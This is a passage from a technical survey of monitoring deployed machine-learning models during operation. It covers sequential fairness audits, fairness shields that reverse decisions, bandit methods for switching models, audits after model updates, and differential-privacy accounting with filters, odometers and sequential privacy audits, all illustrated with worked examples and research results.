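(Strictly, the upper maximum is a limit that the rates can approach.) At Λ = 2.77, the answers are 16 times as likely under the best violating explanation as under the best compliant one, and the auditor declares a violation. At Λ = −1.56, they are 4.75 times as likely under the best compliant explanation, and the auditor declares compliance.

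If the bank's June model approves 52 of 100 applicants in one group and 38 of 100 in the other, the best violating pair of rates is 52% and 38%. The best compliant pair is about 47.5% and 42.5%, as close to the data as the tolerance allows. Λ is then 0.82, so the audit continues. If the approval rates hold, Λ grows in proportion to the number of applicants and reaches 2.77 at about 340 per group. The betting test needed about 455 pairs for the same gap.

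For a given sample size, Λ grows roughly with the square of the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. June's gap is nine points over the tolerance. If it were only half a point over, the audit would need more than 100,000 applicants per group, and if it were exactly at the five-point tolerance, Λ would hover around zero. With 4,000 queries, an audit of a model whose gap is close to the tolerance will usually end undecided, however well the auditor chooses the stopping limits.

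Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested this on two datasets of US incomes, one from the American Community Survey (ACS) for California in 2018 and the older Adult dataset. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. The auditor had one of three levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor saw only the decision. At the next, the auditor saw the score between 0 and 1 that determines the decision, and at the highest, the logit, which is the raw number the model converts into that score. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 audits of the more thoroughly trained of two models.

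| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, often undecided |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751, often undecided | 2,757, often undecided | 2,512, often undecided |

Using logits reduced the resources needed for the first audit by more than two thirds, but it didn't help with equal opportunity and made the results worse on the ACS data. Audits that use scores or logits also call for caution because they compare the two groups' average scores rather than their approval rates. For example, if the cutoff is 0.5, half of the men score 0.9 and half 0.4, and half of the women score 0.6 and half 0.1, the model approves 50% of each group, but their average scores differ by 0.3.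 Pitsiorlas and colleagues call these audits proxies and don't present them as tests of the legal rule.

Equal opportunity again leaves fewer cases to count, and the Adult audits could draw on only 3,362 people who actually earned more than $50,000. With access to decisions only, 16 of the 20 audits reached no verdict. A conventional test that used the whole budget was right every time in this case, but the comparison is unfair to the sequential method because the conventional test had by then seen everyone the researchers used to calculate the true gap.

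The stopping limits of 2.77 and −1.56 come from a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, set for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a violation and a 20% risk of missing one. Wald's test compares two fully specified hypotheses, but here the rates under each hypothesis are those that best fit the answers already seen. The formula also assumes independent draws, whereas these come from a finite file without replacement. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore describe the limits as operational and claim no exact error rates for them.

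The difference can matter early in an audit. Suppose the first five answers are approvals for three men and refusals for two women. Λ is then 3.1, and the rule, applied from the first query, declares a violation. If a model approves half of each sex at random and the file holds equal numbers of both, this result or its mirror image occurs at the fifth query in about 4% of audits, which uses up most of the 5% allowance in one step. In the experiments with decisions only, wrong verdicts were rare except for one model with an equal-opportunity gap of less than one point, which the auditor rejected in 2 of 20 audits. Twenty audits are too few to estimate an error rate, but a regulator seeking to impose a fine would be safer with a test whose error rate is proven.

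### Changing the cheapest decisions

A shield, unlike a monitor, changes decisions before they take effect. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) set the number of decisions in advance, say 100, and require the gap to be within a limit after the last one. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for reversing it. The shield must meet the limit in every possible run while minimizing the expected penalty.

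The calculation runs backwards from the end. A finished run that meets the limit has a remaining cost of 0, and one that breaks it has an infinite cost. At every earlier point, with v as the expected remaining cost, the shield compares

$$v(\text{keep}) \quad \text{with} \quad c + v(\text{reverse})$$

where c is the cost of reversing this recommendation, and it takes the cheaper option. Averaging the result over all the applicants who might come next gives v one step earlier. Done naively, this means going through every possible history. But the gap depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many of them were approved, so the shield needs a table of these four counts and nothing else. For 100 decisions, building it took about a second.

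For example, four applicants arrive from groups A, B, A and B, in that order. The model recommends approval half the time, and each reversal of a recommendation carries a penalty of 1. (A real shield doesn't know the order and averages over the possibilities.) The groups' approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, so with two people per group, both groups must get the same number of approvals. The model approves the first applicant and recommends refusing the second.

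- If the shield reverses the refusal, it pays 1 now. The third decision is then free, but the fourth has to even things out and will contradict the model half the time. The expected total is 1.5.
- If it keeps the refusal, it pays nothing now. It must then refuse the third applicant and approve the fourth, whatever the model recommends. Each of these has an even chance of contradicting the model, so the expected total is 1.

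The shield keeps the refusal and waits, because the later recommendations may happen to correct the imbalance for free.

The shield needs a forecast of who will apply and what the model will recommend. If the forecast is wrong, the final gap still stays within the limit, but the shield may reverse more decisions than necessary. Cano and colleagues used a very crude forecast in which approval and refusal were equally likely. They also counted every reversal equally, so the shield aimed to make as few as possible. Their paper suggests counting a reversal more heavily when the model is more confident, so that the shield would reverse borderline cases first, but leaves that to later work.

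The experiments tested the shields on COMPAS, Adult, a German credit file and a file of bank marketing calls, with limits between 5 and 20 points. The models never exceeded the limit with a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity (after 100 decisions) and in 65% for equal opportunity (after 75).

The zero follows from the design, so the 44% is more informative, though some of it is due to chance rather than to the models. If 50 people from each group apply and a perfectly fair model approves half of them on average, the groups' approval rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points in about 27% of runs. Whether a shield should correct such gaps depends on what fairness means. Cano's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), holds that a considerable gap that closes too slowly is a problem even if it would disappear in the long run. People who care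 about whether the model itself tends to favour one group will see many of the shield's reversals as corrections of noise.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. With a 10-point limit on demographic parity, accuracy fell by less than 4% on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, and by 7 to 9% on the marketing data. With the same limit on equal opportunity, it fell by 8 to 12% on Adult, 16 to 20% on COMPAS and 52 to 60% on German Credit. The paper calls the loss small in most cases, which is true of demographic parity but hardly of equal opportunity. The losses under equal opportunity are probably larger because the shield gets the information on whether an applicant deserved approval only after deciding, so its decision has to meet the fairness limit in either case. Even so, the shield got this information far sooner in the experiments than a lender would.

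Organisations keep making decisions after the first 100, and restarting the shield for each new hundred can leave a large gap in approval rates overall. Suppose the first hundred applicants include one from A and 99 from B, and all are refused. The second hundred include 99 from A and one from B, and all are approved. The gap is zero within each hundred, but across all 200 decisions A's approval rate is 99% and B's is 1%.

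A "dynamic" shield avoids this by recalculating its table at the start of each period with the earlier decisions included. It can also be more lenient than a "static" shield, which starts afresh each period. In the thesis's example, the limit is 20 points and the first 1,000 decisions leave A at 50% and B at 35%. In the next 1,000, the dynamic shield would allow 50% for A and 72% for B, because B is catching up, but the static shield would not. Over ten periods of 50 decisions, the dynamic shield met the limit in every run. The static shield met it in about 96% of runs for demographic parity and in all runs for equal opportunity, although the condition that guarantees its success never held.

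### Nudging instead of forcing

These shields can be abrupt. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, give the example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space. Each should get half of the ads, and a share between 40% and 60% is tolerable. If company A has had 40 of the first 100 ads and the next goes to B, A's share drops to 40/101, or 39.6%, so a simple shield that enforces the 40% minimum gives the ad to A. One ad earlier or later, it might not have intervened. Because it acts only when A's share would fall below the minimum, it never steers that share back towards 50%.

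An energy shield reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises with the imbalance. The name comes from physics, where a ball in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point. One of the functions in the paper's simulations is

$$\zeta(x) = 1 - e^{-128(x-0.5)^2}$$

where x is A's share so far. If A is behind, the shield leaves every ad for A alone and turns an ad for B into one for A with probability ζ(x). That probability is about 1% when A's share is 49%, 27% at 45% and 72% at 40%. So at 40/100 the shield will probably step in, but it may also let the share slip below the floor.

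The shield and the system that places the ads push A's share in opposite directions, and the share settles where the two balance. If the system alone would give A 30% of the ads, this shield raises the share to about 46% in the long run by reversing roughly 16% of all decisions. To reach 50%, the lowest point of the bowl must lie somewhat above 50%, and the shield must reverse 20% of decisions. No shield could reach 50% with fewer reversals, because 20% is the difference between 30% and 50%.

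Cano and colleagues prove that A's share converges to this balance point. They also bound the probability that the share is outside the tolerated range after t ads. For a balance point of 50%, the bound is 2e^(−t/3200), which falls below 5% after about 11,800 ads. In simulations the violations stopped much sooner, so the bound greatly overestimates the risk. To design a shield, they calculate the exact probabilities for an initial stretch and use the bound only after that.

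The results so far assume that the system's own tendency stays fixed. If that tendency changes in unknown ways, the share may not converge, but a steep enough function still keeps it within bounds. With the function above, the share stays between about 43% and 57% in the long run, whatever the system does.

For two groups of loan applicants, the shield uses the approval gap instead. It keeps decisions that narrow the gap and may reverse those that widen it, again with a probability that depends on the size of the gap. Cano and colleagues compared this shield with the static and dynamic shields on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, using models trained in three ways. Each run covered 500 people. The table gives results for the models trained without regard to fairness, for three of the six combinations of dataset and group, and the average over all 18 cases.

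| Data and groups | Final gap in points (energy / static / dynamic) | Decisions reversed (energy / static / dynamic) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 3.7 / 6.0 / 11.8 | 29 / 21 / 12 |
| Adult, gender | 1.4 / 6.9 / 13.0 | 38 / 23 / 10 |
| German Credit, gender | 9.5 / 5.3 / 7.5 | 0.6 / 12 / 3 |
| Average of all 18 | 2.6 / 3.6 / 7.2 | 25 / 24 / 6 |

On average the energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but the shields had different targets. The static and dynamic shields had to keep the gap under 15 points. The energy shield had the same limit in the short term and a long-term goal of 7.5 points. The dynamic shield kept within its limit with a quarter as many reversals as the energy shield, so an organisation content with a 15-point gap has little reason to prefer the energy shield. On German Credit the energy shield hardly intervened and finished above its long-term goal, which it is only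 guaranteed to reach eventually. The comparison counts reversals but does not measure their effect on accuracy.

### Similar people, different decisions

In the run of four applicants, the shield had to refuse the third, from group A, because the first had been approved and the second refused. If the first and third applicants had the same income, debts and job, they got different decisions only because of the order in which they arrived. An energy shield also makes random choices, so even two identical applicants with identical histories before them can get different decisions. Many people would call such differences unfair, and they conflict with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

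*Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges this objection but does little to answer it. The thesis says that strict rules about groups can violate individual fairness, and vice versa, and that methods which adjust a model's outputs after training, as shields do, tend to compromise individual fairness. It then focuses on group fairness. The 2024 paper offers two partial remedies. Costs based on the model's confidence would concentrate reversals on borderline applicants, for whom the model had little reason to prefer either answer. Where people make the final decision, the shield could adjust only the advice they receive.

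*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) proposes a rule that a decision may be more generous than earlier decisions about similar people, but not harsher. The third applicant's refusal would break this rule. A shield could not simply adopt the rule, because every approval it granted to close a gap would oblige it to approve all similar applicants afterwards, and the shield might then be unable to keep the gap within the limit.

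A bank could instead lower the cutoff score for everyone in group B. Two people from that group with the same score would then get the same answer on any given day, although people with equal scores from different groups might not. The bank would lose the shield's guarantee for each run, because a cutoff controls the gap only on average.

The experiments measured group gaps, accuracy and the number of reversals, so it is unknown how often shields give similar people different decisions in practice. The experiments also kept the stream of applicants the same whatever the shield decided. Cano and colleagues note that their calculation could account for applicants who respond to earlier decisions, but they have not yet studied that case.

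## An experiment in switching models when fairness declines

An organisation can replace the model instead of correcting individual decisions with a shield. To do this, it needs other models ready and a way to tell which of them is currently the fairest.

*Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* takes one such system through the whole cycle of assessment and response. Marco Anisetti, Claudio Ardagna, Nicola Bena, Ernesto Damiani and Paolo Panero, a group around the University of Milan, posted a first version in 2023 and revised it in 2024. Bena (2024), in *New Paper Accepted*, traces the idea to two 2020 papers on certifying and evaluating models, which the group then extended to models in operation.

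### How the method picks a model

The method starts from a property, which the Milan group defines as a name and a score function. The function turns a model's behaviour on execution traces into a number. In the experiment, the models predict bail for people detained before trial, and the property is fairness. To score a model, the researchers vary only the gender and race on a record and calculate the variance of the predicted bail.

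Suppose a model predicts 10,000 dollars when a record describes a white man or a white woman, and 14,000 when the same record is changed to describe a black man or a black woman (the figures are invented). In thousands of dollars, the mean is 12 and the variance is 4. A model that predicts 12,000 in all four cases has a variance of zero, the best possible score.

With this score, developers can use every record as evidence without waiting for ground-truth labels. However, the score doesn't measure demographic parity. A model that never uses gender or race always has a variance of zero, which is a perfect score. If the bank's model doesn't take the applicant's group as an input, it would get a perfect score in June, even though its approval rates were 14 points apart. A model that sets the same bail for everyone would also get a perfect score, so developers have to check accuracy separately.

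The method treats the choice between candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds without wasting many coins. Each candidate has a Beta distribution, which describes what is known so far about its rate of good results, a number between 0 and 1. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, a candidate with s good results and f bad ones has the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), so Beta(110, 2) stands for 109 good results and one bad one, and its mean is 98%.

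Thompson sampling is a method for choosing which candidate to test next. It draws one random number from each candidate's distribution, tests the candidate with the highest number and updates that candidate's distribution with the result. A candidate with few results has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes high enough for it to be tested again, while a candidate with many bad results is rarely retested.

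The evaluation window has no fixed length. The method uses the current distributions to calculate regret, the possible loss from settling on the present leader when another candidate is really better. The window closes when the 95th percentile of the regret is below 1%. If one simulated 1,000 plausible sets of true rates, the loss would then be under 1% in at least 950 of them. Once the window closes, the leader goes into service, or stays in service if it is already in use.

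This rule is sensible for choosing a model because it spends no time separating candidates that are practically equal. However, it doesn't provide the uniform guarantees that sequential tests offer, and the 95% probability is only as reliable as the Beta distributions used to calculate it.

When a new window opens, the method carries over part of the old evidence. With a memory of 10%, Beta(110, 2) becomes Beta(11, 1). Suppose the model then gets worse, and only 40 of its next 50 results are good. If the method had kept all the evidence, the distribution would now be Beta(150, 12), with a mean of 93%, and the model would still look excellent. With the 10% memory, it is Beta(51, 11), with a mean of 82%, which is close to the 80% of recent results that were good.

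Forgetting can also erase much of a strong candidate's lead. In the example, the second number fell from 2 to 1 rather than to 0.2, so the mean dropped from 98% to 92% before any new result came in. A weaker candidate with Beta(100, 10) would go to Beta(10, 1) and keep its mean of 91%. The stronger candidate's lead would shrink from seven points to less than one, and it would have to regain most of the difference in the next window.

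### Replacing a model before the window closes

The Milan group adds early substitution so that a model that gets much worse in the middle of a window can be replaced before the window closes. The method calculates an assurance level by comparing the model in use with the best candidate at that moment. It then uses the recent levels to calculate a degradation, which is how far the model has fallen behind, and replaces the model as soon as the degradation exceeds a limit.

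If three successive assurance levels are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the degradation is 0.2. With a limit of 0.10, the method replaces the model immediately, and with a limit of 0.25 it keeps the model for now. A low limit protects people sooner but also triggers more replacements because of chance drops.

### The Connecticut experiment

The Milan group tested the method on more than four million rows of pre-trial detention records from Connecticut. They trained five Naive Bayes models on random subsets of the data and dropped one before the run-time tests. Naive Bayes is a simple type of model that treats each feature as separate evidence. The group ran ten experiments and added no artificial degradation, so any change in the scores came from the records themselves.

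The number of model changes fell from 34 with a memory of 5% to 20 with 10% and 16 with 25%. At 25%, a window lasted 157 traces on average.

Fewer changes are convenient for an organisation that has to explain its decisions. But a longer memory is designed to favour the model in use, whether or not it is the better choice. The records don't show when a model really got worse, so there is no way to tell whether the 18 changes that disappeared were needless. Chugg and colleagues could separate true alarms from false ones because they had replaced a fair model with an unfair one at a known moment. A similar test here would have shown how long the method keeps an unfair model in use.

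The candidate models were also very similar, since they used the same algorithm and data source and differed only in their randomly selected training records. It is therefore hard to say how well the method would work with a pool of very different models, which is what an organisation would want in reserve.

The group reports that 89% of early substitutions were correct. The share was 81% with a limit of 0.05 and 92% with a limit of 0.25, as expected if a higher limit filters out flukes. The method picked the right successor in 93% of cases. Early substitution added 4.68% to the running time, which few organisations would notice.

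The group also calculated a cumulative residual error, a running total of the error that remains despite the substitutions. It rose from 163.67 to 243.63 across the settings they compared, an increase of almost half. They warn against using it as an absolute measure of quality. It has no natural scale, so a court could use it to rank the settings but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

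### How much the 89% proves

An early decision counts as "correct" here if the method's own later ranking agreed with it. The 89% therefore measures consistency, and shows that the method's choice seldom changes between the middle and the end of a window. But the early decision and the final ranking tend to agree because they are based partly on the same traces, and both can be wrong if the score itself is misleading.

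Luck may also account for a good part of the figure. Four equally good candidates would each finish first about a quarter of the time. If a replacement counts as correct whenever the outgoing model doesn't finish first, about three quarters of random replacements would be correct. Memory lowers that share because it helps the model in use stay ahead. Still, the result would be more informative if it were compared with the score of a method that replaced models at random. The 93% for successors is harder to reach by luck.

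A more basic weakness is that the assurance level is relative to the best candidate. Suppose all four candidates give good results 95% of the time, and then the population changes and all four drop to 60%. The model in use is still as good as the best candidate, so its assurance level stays high and the system keeps using it. That is reasonable, since no better model is available, but the operator gets no warning, and a warning might have led to retraining or to people making the decisions for a while. The assurance level also falls if another candidate improves while the model in use stays exactly as fair as it was.

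Adding an absolute limit alongside the relative one would solve this. The five-point limit in the bank's assessment cycle is an example. The method already calculates the scores needed to apply an absolute limit.

According to the abstract, the method "continuously guarantees a stable non-functional behavior" and applies to any machine-learning model. The supporting experiment covers one type of model and one property. Whether the method works for other properties depends largely on whether someone can write a suitable score function. One for explainability is easy to imagine, such as a score for how similar the feature attributions are for similar applicants. No score function could establish differential privacy, because it is a property of the training procedure. Even demographic parity is hard to score this way, because an approval gap can't be measured from a single trace.

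The group's later work hasn't filled this gap. *ML Assurance in 6G-Enabled Edge-Cloud Continuum Workflows* (Berto, 2025) defines confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine-learning models and reports an experiment on integrity, but it evaluates models without switching between them. Bena, Anisetti, Damiani and colleagues (2026) turned to certification in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*. Bena's news page lists papers up to December 2025 on data poisoning, drones and the assessment of trustworthy AI, but none of the titles mentions model substitution.

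### Telling whether the new model is fairer

An independent check of a model switch would compare the old and new models on fresh cases. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) examined how reliable such a comparison is. They simulated models that an organisation updates over ten reporting periods, and compared each updated model with the unchanged original on the same labelled cases. Because the data were simulated, they knew how the gap between groups had actually changed and could tell whether each audit's conclusion was right.

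In one set of 2,000 audits, they looked at the gap in true-positive rates, which is the gap used to measure equal opportunity. Each audit used 1,250 cases per period, or 12,500 in all, to test whether the average gap had shrunk or grown by more than half a percentage point, or had stayed within that margin. They computed the intervals in two standard ways from the same data. The intervals were equally wide and differed only in position.

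| Type of interval | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

About one in ten of the more decisive method's conclusions were wrong. In 13 audits it indicated that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. In one audit that Ceross and Zhu highlight, the estimated gap shrank by 1.9 points while the true gap grew by 2.1.

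Chance makes small gaps look larger, on average, than they are. Suppose the old model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model's measured gap, ignoring its direction, averages two points even though its true gap is zero. The new model's measured gap averages the true five points. The comparison therefore shows an average increase of three points instead of five. Repeating it over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but does not correct this error.

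The sample sizes in these audits don't carry over directly to the Connecticut experiment, because the audits needed labels and examined groups rather than altered records. But they do suggest that claiming a smaller gap between groups after a substitution requires far more than 157 cases.

The gap can also shrink because one group fares worse. If the bank replaced its June model with one that approves 38% of each group, the approval gap would vanish because the new model refuses more people in group A. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting the change in each group's rates alongside the gap.

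### A bandit that compares groups

The problem that a single trace has no gap does have a solution within the bandit approach. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, also use Thompson sampling to choose among models trained beforehand. But they give each candidate three Beta distributions: one for its rate of favourable decisions in each of two groups, and one for its accuracy. In every round, the method draws a number from each distribution and computes

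$$U = \rho - \lambda g - c$$

where ρ is the drawn accuracy, g the difference between the two drawn approval rates, and c the cost of using the candidate. The candidate with the highest U makes the next decision. The weight λ says how much accuracy the organisation would give up for a smaller gap.

For example, suppose one model has an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 14 points, and another has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 4 points. Both cost the same. The first model scores higher at λ = 0.1, by 0.836 to 0.816, and the second scores higher at λ = 1, by 0.78 to 0.71. Their scores are equal at λ = 0.3. To use the formula, the organisation has to state a preference that the Milan group's ranking leaves out, since that ranking considers only the property.

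Kher and colleagues prove a limit on the total regret, which here means the difference in U between the best candidate and the ones actually used, added up over all decisions. The limit gets worse as the smallest group gets rarer. One of its terms grows with

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}}$$

where π_min is the smaller group's share of the cases. If group B makes up 5% of the bank's applicants instead of half, this term is about three times as large. Delayed labels slow down the learning of accuracy but not of approval rates.

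They tested the method on seven datasets, with 10,000 runs per dataset and 50,000 cases per run. The candidates were ordinary models, large language models and, in one dataset, groups of human annotators. Each pool of ordinary models contained 18 classifiers, including some that the researchers had deliberately made biased. They calculated every candidate's true accuracy and gap from the full test data, so these figures didn't depend on the method's own estimates.

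Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 comparisons. When only fairness counted, the models it chose on a credit-default dataset had an average gap 0.2 points above that of the fairest candidate, compared with 5.0 points above when the candidates took turns. On US income data with five ethnic groups, the smallest of which made up 3.6% of the people, the differences were 1.5 points with Thompson sampling and 21.4 points with taking turns.

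This is much better evidence than the Connecticut experiment that a bandit can find a fair model in a mixed pool. The main exceptions to the method's advantage were long label delays and runs of 10,000 cases or fewer. A bandit with a short memory starts almost afresh every few hundred cases, so it may get little benefit from Thompson sampling when the score is a group gap. The upward bias in small gaps also contributes, because the two approval rates drawn for a fair candidate with few results can differ enough to make it look unfair.

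The experiments also assume that the population never changes. Old evidence continues to count, so a model with a long good record would stay in use for a long time after it had begun to fail, as in the example with the 93% mean. It seems obvious to try combining the Milan group's memory, which addresses this problem, with the separate distributions, which address the problem of groups.

The two methods also affect people differently during learning. In Kher and colleagues' version, the candidate that wins the draw decides a real case, so some people get their answer from a model that turns out to be unfair. The Milan group's method keeps one model in use at a time and assesses the pool on the recorded traces. That is clearly preferable for bail decisions, but it is then unclear why the method needs a bandit. Bandits are useful when each test has a downside. If the candidates take little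 compute to run and the score requires no label, the method could score all four on every record and compare them directly.

### Retraining, or a different model for each person

Substitution is fast because the replacement already exists, but that also means the replacement was trained on old data. If every model in the bank's pool approved the same shares of good and bad payers as the current one, switching would not reduce the 14-point gap in June. The bank could retrain on the new applicants once enough of their loans had been repaid or had defaulted. A pool is most useful until then, provided that it contains a model with a smaller gap.

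Retraining doesn't reliably restore fairness either. In Davis and colleagues' surgical models, accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell faster for black patients than for white patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the new gap. In predicting deaths, the accuracy gap between women and men grew more slowly with updates but didn't return to its original size. Because these updates were meant only to improve overall calibration, the results don't show how well retraining with a fairness goal would work.

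Recent work on when to update models has mostly had aims other than fairness. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to decide when to retrain. On airline data, the algorithm cut the computing time for updates by 85.4% compared with a threshold rule and had the highest average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, the underlying classifier was barely better than chance under every policy, and the evaluation covered accuracy and running time but not fairness. *EdgeMLBalancer* (2025) switches between models during operation, as the Milan group does, but to cope with the limited resources of small devices.

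Some methods instead choose a model for each case by finding similar past cases and using the model that did best on them. This can correct unfairness that a single score for the whole population misses. For example, a bank's model might be fair on average but treat women in one region badly. The Milan group's method would either keep or replace that model for everybody.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) chooses a model separately for each group. It trains one shared model and an "expert" model for each group, and uses the expert only where it performs better. A group with few records may have too little data to train a better expert, in which case it keeps the shared model. This protects against the problem in the surgical study, where updates can help the large group more than the small one, and against closing a gap by making one group worse off.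 However, the organisation must know each person's group when it makes a decision, and two applicants with the same finances may get different answers because different models assessed them.

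## Proofs and tests of privacy during operation

A bank can narrow an approval gap after finding it, but it can't undo a privacy leak. Once an attacker has worked out that a certain person's record was in the training data, retraining the model or switching it off doesn't change what the attacker knows. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts privacy with computing power, because a processor is free again when a job ends but used privacy budget can't be recovered.

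Leaks are also hard to see in normal traffic, unlike fairness gaps, which show up in the approvals and refusals that the bank records anyway. An attacker may try to find out whether a neighbour's record was used for training by submitting the neighbour's details and looking at the score, and the execution trace looks like that of any other application. Most of the methods below therefore test the training procedure or deliberately attack the model.

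Small leaks also add up. Suppose the bank reports that its 100 borrowers owe 10,000 on average and then, after one more person joins, reports an average of 10,050. Neither average reveals any one person's debt, but together they reveal the newcomer's, which is 101 × 10,050 − 100 × 10,000 = 15,050. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) predicts a similar effect when organisations keep releasing updated models. In an example from *DPolicy* (2025), two independent attacks on different models each make an attacker 75% sure of something, and together make the attacker 90% sure (odds of 3 to 1, multiplied, give 9 to 1).

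This also affects model substitution, since the models in a pool often share training records. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) derives a similar accumulation for ordinary models trained on one dataset, so a pool leaks more than a single model if outsiders can query several of its models.

### Adding up the loss

Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate a limit on the total. By the basic composition theorem, which Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, take as their starting point, the parameters of successive releases from the same data simply add:

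$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} \le \sum_i \delta_i$$

If the bank retrains its model every month with ε = 0.5 on the same people's records, the total ε for the year is at most 12 × 0.5 = 6. With δ = 0, an attacker who mistakes 5% of outsiders for members can correctly identify at most about 8% of members from January's model alone. With all twelve models, the limit rises above 99%, so the guarantee excludes very little, though the actual leakage may be far smaller.

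Customers' queries don't add to this total. Each answer is calculated from a model that already carries the guarantee, so the bank can answer a million queries with January's model and its ε stays at 0.5. That is only true if the training itself had differential privacy. In an alternative called private prediction, an operator protects the answers instead of the model, and every query then uses up some privacy. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) proves that, with noise adapted to the earlier answers, the limit on leakage grows in proportion to the number of queries, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing those answers. (It measures leakage as mutual information, not as ε.)

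The sum for each person also counts only the releases that used that person's data. Sage, a training platform described in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (2019), splits incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and counts the privacy loss from each training run against the blocks it used. The platform stops using a block once it reaches its limit. A bank with enough new applicants could keep retraining indefinitely this way, but it would have to stop using its older records.

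For many small releases, plain addition is too pessimistic. An "advanced" composition theorem, in the version given by Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, allows a small extra failure probability δ′ and limits the total to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta')\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2} + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_i}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_i}+1}$$

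With δ′ = 0.00001, the formula gives a total ε of about 1.6 for a thousand releases at ε = 0.01, compared with 10 by addition. For the bank's twelve retrainings, the formula gives 9.8, which is worse than the 6 from addition, so the bank should add the ε values instead.

### Filters and odometers

The composition theorems originally required every ε to be fixed in advance. A bank may prefer to choose ε as it goes. After the employer's closure in June, for example, it might accept a larger ε for one month to get a more accurate model. Rogers and colleagues defined two tools that allow this. A privacy filter stops the releases before they exceed a budget set beforehand. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far, with a guarantee that covers every point in the sequence simultaneously.

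Suppose the bank sets a budget of ε = 3 for the year. It spends 0.5 a month from January to May, or 2.5 in all, and then requests ε = 1 in June. The filter blocks this because the total would be 3.5. The bank can train June's model with the remaining 0.5 or wait until it has data from new people. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) describes this simplest version, in which the data handler checks the sums of ε and δ before each release.

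Rogers and colleagues prove that plain addition works both as a filter and as an odometer. Putting amounts chosen along the way into the advanced formula does not necessarily give a valid limit. Whitehouse and colleagues solved most of this problem with a filter that stops before

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 > \varepsilon$$

where the sums include the next planned release. It is as economical as advanced composition, so choosing the amounts along the way costs almost nothing. Odometers are slightly more expensive in some cases, and Rogers and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Like confidence sequences, they need a somewhat wider margin to be right at every moment.

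*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether filters can do better by keeping the whole distribution of possible privacy losses instead of a single ε. This exact accounting is valid when the losses are fixed in advance, but it can fail when someone chooses each release in response to earlier results. When it fails, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of rounds.

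*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers filters that also use the released outputs. In one construction, each release has a small chance of leaking anything, say about 1 in 1,000. A filter that uses the outputs can allow roughly a thousand releases and stop at the first leak. A filter that uses only the procedures has to stop after a few, because it can't detect whether the leak has already happened. But a stopping point that depends on the outputs may itself reveal something about the data, and some natural-looking stopping rules of this kind break the privacy guarantee. Plain addition is safer for a bank that retrains twelve times a year.

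All these filters rely on the stated ε being right. If a programmer leaves out the noise by mistake, the bank's records will still show 0.5 for that month. Finding such a mistake requires testing the outputs.

### Betting against a privacy claim

*Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) adapts the betting method for fairness audits to audits of differential privacy. The auditor chooses two datasets, one with a certain person's record and one without it, then repeats the following steps.

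1. Run the procedure once on each dataset. Call the outputs X and Y.
2. Convert each output into a number with a "witness function" f, which should give X higher values than Y on average. The largest average difference that any f in a suitable class can achieve is called the maximum mean discrepancy.
3. Subtract the largest average difference that the claimed ε and δ allow, which is

$$\tau = \sqrt{2}\left(1 - \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

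4. Bet on the result. The auditor's wealth K starts at 1 and changes to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t\,[f_t(X_t) - f_t(Y_t) - \tau]\right)$$

5. Reject the privacy claim if K reaches 20. As in the fairness test, this limits the chance of ever rejecting a true claim to 5%.

The audit learns both f and the stake λ from earlier outputs.

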